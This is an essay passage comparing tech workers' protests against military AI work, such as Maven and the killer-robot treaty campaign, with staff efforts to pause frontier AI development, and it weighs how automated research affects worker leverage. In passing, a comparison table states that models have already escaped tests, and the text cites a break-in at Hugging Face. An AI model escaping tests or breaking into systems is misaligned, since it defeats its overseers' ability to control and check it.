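Laura Nolan had worked at Google for nine years when a colleague told her that her team would have to help build air-gapped data centres for Maven. In an interview with the Internet Health Report (2022), she said she finally decided to leave because of Google's AI Principles, which she thought left room for a lot of surveillance. She also expected to speak more freely outside the company. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots contacted her after she talked to The New York Times, and she appears on the programme for its November 2019 briefing in Geneva, *How to Ban Killer Robots, and Why It's Time* (2019).

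Liz O'Sullivan ran data operations at Clarifai, a start-up that also worked on Maven. In January 2019 she asked its chief executive, Matt Zeiler, to sign a pledge against autonomous weapons. Zeiler called a company meeting and announced he was willing to sell such technology to the government, O'Sullivan wrote in the ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019), and she quit. Within three weeks of publishing the essay she spoke as a guest in Geneva, and that October she addressed an event in New York that more than 100 UN delegates attended, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019).

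O'Sullivan's job was to explain to diplomats how these systems work. In the Nobel Women's Initiative's *I was ready to risk it all*, she gives the example of a model trained on a million photographs of cats, which may fail when a dog appears in the picture. An academic could have explained that too, but the engineers could also describe working inside these companies. O'Sullivan wrote that Maven might only count objects or might be a targeting system for killer drones, and that a tech worker had no way to tell which. Both women had also given up jobs, which made them more credible and gave reporters a story.

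The coalition used such people to argue that the industry supported it. In October 2019 its representative told the UN General Assembly that a treaty had "the firm support of the technology sector", according to Human Rights Watch (2019). This was an exaggeration, since the statement counted only dozens of companies. Amazon had not answered the coalition's letter, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Rise of the tech workers*.

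The engineers' effect on governments is hard to see. By the coalition's count, 16 countries raised the subject at the General Assembly in 2013 and 36 in 2016, before any of these engineers had testified. The number rose from 34 in 2017 to 49 in 2018, the year Gaber spoke, but the UN secretary-general also condemned the weapons that year. In 2019 the number fell to about 41. Castelino reported in 2018 that 26 countries wanted a ban, while France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed negotiating any new law. By October 2019, 30 countries wanted a ban.

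### The 2018 pledge and the 2026 decision

In the summer of 2018, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, organised the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). Signers called on governments to pass laws against lethal autonomous weapons and promised to "neither participate in nor support" their development, manufacture, trade or use until such laws existed. The Future of Life Institute (2018) announced that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by July. They included Google DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk.

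By the spring of 2026, both Google and Musk's xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose. These agreements do not prove that either company has helped build an autonomous weapon, but the pledge included no inspections to detect such work and no penalties for it.

Governments took a small step towards replacing the pledge with rules on 21 November 2026. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to work on an international instrument over the next two years. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", so the text uses "elaborate" instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The countries have yet to decide whether the instrument will be legally binding, and which weapons it will ban or only regulate.

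Seven countries wanted to begin formal negotiations, and most supported work on a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker wording. There is no evidence that the tech workers' testimony, most of it given years earlier, affected the outcome.

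### How the two settings differ

The table compares a contract like Maven with the development of frontier AI.

| | Weapons contract | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|
| What staff refuse | A side contract | The core product |
| The harm | Partly present; armies were already using drones to kill | Mostly forecast, though models have already escaped tests |
| Refusers' own wealth | Hardly depends on the contract | Often depends on the product, through equity |
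| Who could take over | Many defence and software firms | A few rival labs, and increasingly AI itself |
| Who has to act | The employer, to end its own part | Governments, to restrain every lab |
| Checking success | Outsiders can see a contract end, but not always what replaces it | A lab can continue research out of sight |

The first difference is probably the most important. In the inequality that describes an employer's choice, a demand to stop frontier training raises V from the value of one contract to nearly the value of the whole company.

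Belfield's idea that AI staff might have a veto over military work also depended on what companies were already doing. In 2020 few of the best-known AI organisations did weapons research for the US government. Managers and officials who wanted to change that needed researchers to cooperate, so researchers could block the change by refusing. Frontier labs already train more capable models as their normal business, so staff who want to stop that work are asking for a change that executives and investors can block.

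A pause would also cost staff money. Suppose an engineer owns $1 million of shares in a large company. Dropping a contract worth 0.01 per cent of the company's value would cost that engineer $100. If a pause cut a frontier lab's value by 30 per cent, someone with the same holding would lose $300,000. Laura Nolan pointed out that Google's executives were not neutral about Maven because they were paid largely in stock, and the same is true of many researchers at frontier labs. Wealth can also make dissent easier, since a researcher who has already sold some shares can afford to resign. But owning shares gives those who stay a reason to hope that the danger is exaggerated.

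People agree less easily about a forecast than about something that has happened. Opponents of autonomous weapons faced a milder form of this problem, because there would be no figures on the harm until armies used the weapons. But they could point to early examples, such as Israel's Harop drone, which finds enemy radar and dives into it on its own. The survey by Zhang and colleagues also found that most of their field agreed with them, and that most opponents of such work said they would avoid the project, complain to a superior and sign a petition. People who fear extinction can cite the break-in at Hugging Face, but the argument from that event to extinction takes several more steps, and their colleagues disagree about each one.

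Lab staff seem to have more leverage than Maven engineers did, because many firms could take over Maven from Google but few can train the most capable models. If all the researchers at one leading lab stopped, the world would lose a good part of its capacity for frontier research. But the remaining labs would still be racing one another, so the effect might be a delay of some months. Having no part in the work could also satisfy a Maven engineer, but it would do little for someone who expects AI to kill everyone regardless of which company builds it.

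This is why so many lab staff address governments, as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did in July 2026. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) treats AI workers as geopolitical actors who can steer the technology towards or away from harm. Its examples include Maven, the debate over autonomous weapons and the letter against Project Nimbus. Of these three, workers got what they asked for only in the Maven case, where they were asking their employer.

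O'Sullivan said a weapons treaty would have to be auditable and enforceable. That is difficult when software may be the only difference between a drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't. A pause in AI research would be at least as hard to verify. Outsiders might notice a very large training run from the computing power it needs, but a few people can develop a better training method in private. Staff could help verify a pause, because someone on a lab's pretraining team would know whether it was real.

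### Whether AI workers' power is near its peak

In May 2026 Lovely argued that researchers at the leading labs are working to make themselves obsolete and that, if they succeed, their leverage will disappear before everyone else's. Once AI can do all of a lab's research, the company can buy chips instead of paying its most expensive employees. Lovely expected this to happen after the end of the year, but urged staff to use their power while they had it.

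AI already does much of the work of AI research and development. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Also in September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

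OpenAI published more uneven results in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). OpenAI described humans as "still central". In September it had said people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

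*TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) tested AI models' judgement about experiments, the skill that might be expected to protect researchers for longest. Each model designed experiments for eight open-ended research problems and drew conclusions from the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments every time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The uncertainty was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, and the models did not have to choose which problem was worth solving. The leading models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

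AI that speeds researchers up affects their leverage differently from AI that replaces them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a training script run faster, some with Claude Fable 5 and others with the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered a single task, but the figure is useful as an example.

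Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 researchers go on strike just as a new model makes everyone 1.8 times as productive. The 60 who stay can now do the work that 108 did before, so the lab produces more than it did before the strike. But a rival of the same size with an equally good model can do the work of 180, so the strike still leaves the lab 40 per cent behind, as it would have with the old model. Suppose instead that AI does 90 per cent of the research by itself and people do the rest. The same strike then slows the lab by only 4 per cent, unless the strikers do something that neither their colleagues nor the AI can.

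Lovely is therefore probably right about the direction, but the evidence does not yet show that leverage has peaked for people at the top of the profession. The labs still rely on them for important decisions, and better tools may have made each of them more valuable. Ordinary engineers' leverage seems to have peaked years ago, for reasons that had little to do with automated research. Lovely also thought that AI workers had a lot of influence over whether their bosses signed with the Pentagon, but he overestimated it, since Google had just signed despite workers' objections.

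For anyone worried about safety, automation may also leave power with the wrong people. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model they report agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other humans and 50 per cent for a coin toss. Labs may therefore need people to direct safety research for some time, but the researchers whose strike would delay the next model may be easier to automate.

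AI could also reduce the number of employees able to expose a project. An engineer who writes part of a system may work out what it is for and tell somebody. If AI agents write most of the code, a lab can start a project that only a few people know about. Gaber warned the UN in 2018 that companies would hide more from their staff as automation made technology harder to understand.

### Present harms and extinction

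Staff who object to military work and staff who fear extinction from AI can want different things from the same company. A lab could give up all its military customers and keep trying to build superintelligence, which would satisfy many of the first group but none of the second. It could also stop training new models and keep selling its existing ones to the Pentagon.

The two groups also disagree about government. Many who fear extinction want the US government to lead an international effort to control AI development, which would give more say over AI to the government whose wars the other group refuses to supply. Some also want the most careful lab to stay ahead, and would accept a good deal of defence work to keep it there. To someone like Laura Nolan, who regards surveillance and analysis as part of the weapon, a careful lab that supplies them is still helping to kill people.

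The two groups have also publicly distanced themselves from each other. O'Sullivan wrote in 2019 that she was not talking about the Terminator, and that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in her lifetime. Biddle contrasts Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind over its current military contracts, with the wave of researchers who quit because AI might someday turn on humanity. The distinction helps people who want to hold a company accountable for what it is doing now, since managers may find it easier to discuss a distant catastrophe than a particular airstrike. But the researchers' concerns can no longer be dismissed as science fiction when a company plans to automate its own researchers by 2028, even if it misses that date.

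People can hold both fears. Liguori's farewell letter also called racing to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea". Google's Anca Dragan signed both the 2018 weapons pledge and *Pacing the Frontier*. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the weapons pledge, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be made safe. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

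The two groups' demands overlap mainly on staff rights. Both need whistleblower protection, and Gaber's request to governments in 2018 was much like the one the right-to-warn signers made six years later. Both would also benefit from a right to know what their work is for and to refuse it. They can agree that a person should approve every decision to kill, though one group is concerned about what armies do and the other about what software might do. Their agreement doesn't extend to the second group's most important question, whether the lab should be building the next model at all.

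### Which parts of the method transfer

Testimony should carry over well to frontier AI. Diplomats who wanted to understand image recognition in 2018 could have asked almost any computer science professor. Today only a lab's own staff, and the few outsiders it lets in, know how an unreleased model behaves. They have more to tell than O'Sullivan had, although they may be under stricter confidentiality agreements.

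Experts can also put a subject on the agenda, sometimes quickly. The coalition against killer robots launched in early 2013, and by the end of that year the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had agreed to discuss them. Belfield argued that experts have most influence at this stage, while an issue is new and the terms of debate are unsettled, and he expected their influence to shrink afterwards. Moving from discussing the weapons to "elaborating" rules for them then took 13 years. If talks on frontier AI began now and went at the same speed, they would reach that point in 2039, 11 years after OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher.

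An agreement on frontier AI would be easier in one respect, because far fewer than 128 countries have companies that can build it, and those few could agree without waiting for the rest. But the United States would have to join, and it has resisted binding rules on weapons. China told the UN in 2019 that it favoured a binding treaty on fully autonomous weapons, which it described as "future weapons yet non-existent". By that description, China was offering to give up something nobody had, which is easy to do. Lab executives who support having the ability to slow down later are making a similarly easy offer until they say what would make them use it.

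Shared red lines carry over from weapons contracts to frontier AI when they describe a specific act that someone inside the company would notice. "No weapon that attacks without human approval" meets this test, although the pledge failed because nobody enforced it. A lab could similarly promise that people, not AI systems, will keep deciding whether to scale up, pause or release a model, and staff would know if it broke that promise. This would be a much smaller commitment than a pause, but rival labs could adopt it without any of them falling behind.

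Of the tactics used against weapons contracts, withholding labour carries over least well to frontier AI. It worked at Google when the company could grant the demand without losing much and believed that people it needed might leave. A strike to halt frontier training could also threaten a lab with the loss of people it needs, for as long as research depends on people, but the lab would lose much more by agreeing. It might lose less if staff at several labs asked for a pause that would begin only when all the labs had agreed to it, since no company would then fall behind the others. That would require organisers at most of the leading companies, including those in China, and some way to catch a lab that cheated. So far, staff at one frontier lab have voted to unionise, in one country, and they did not ask for a pause.
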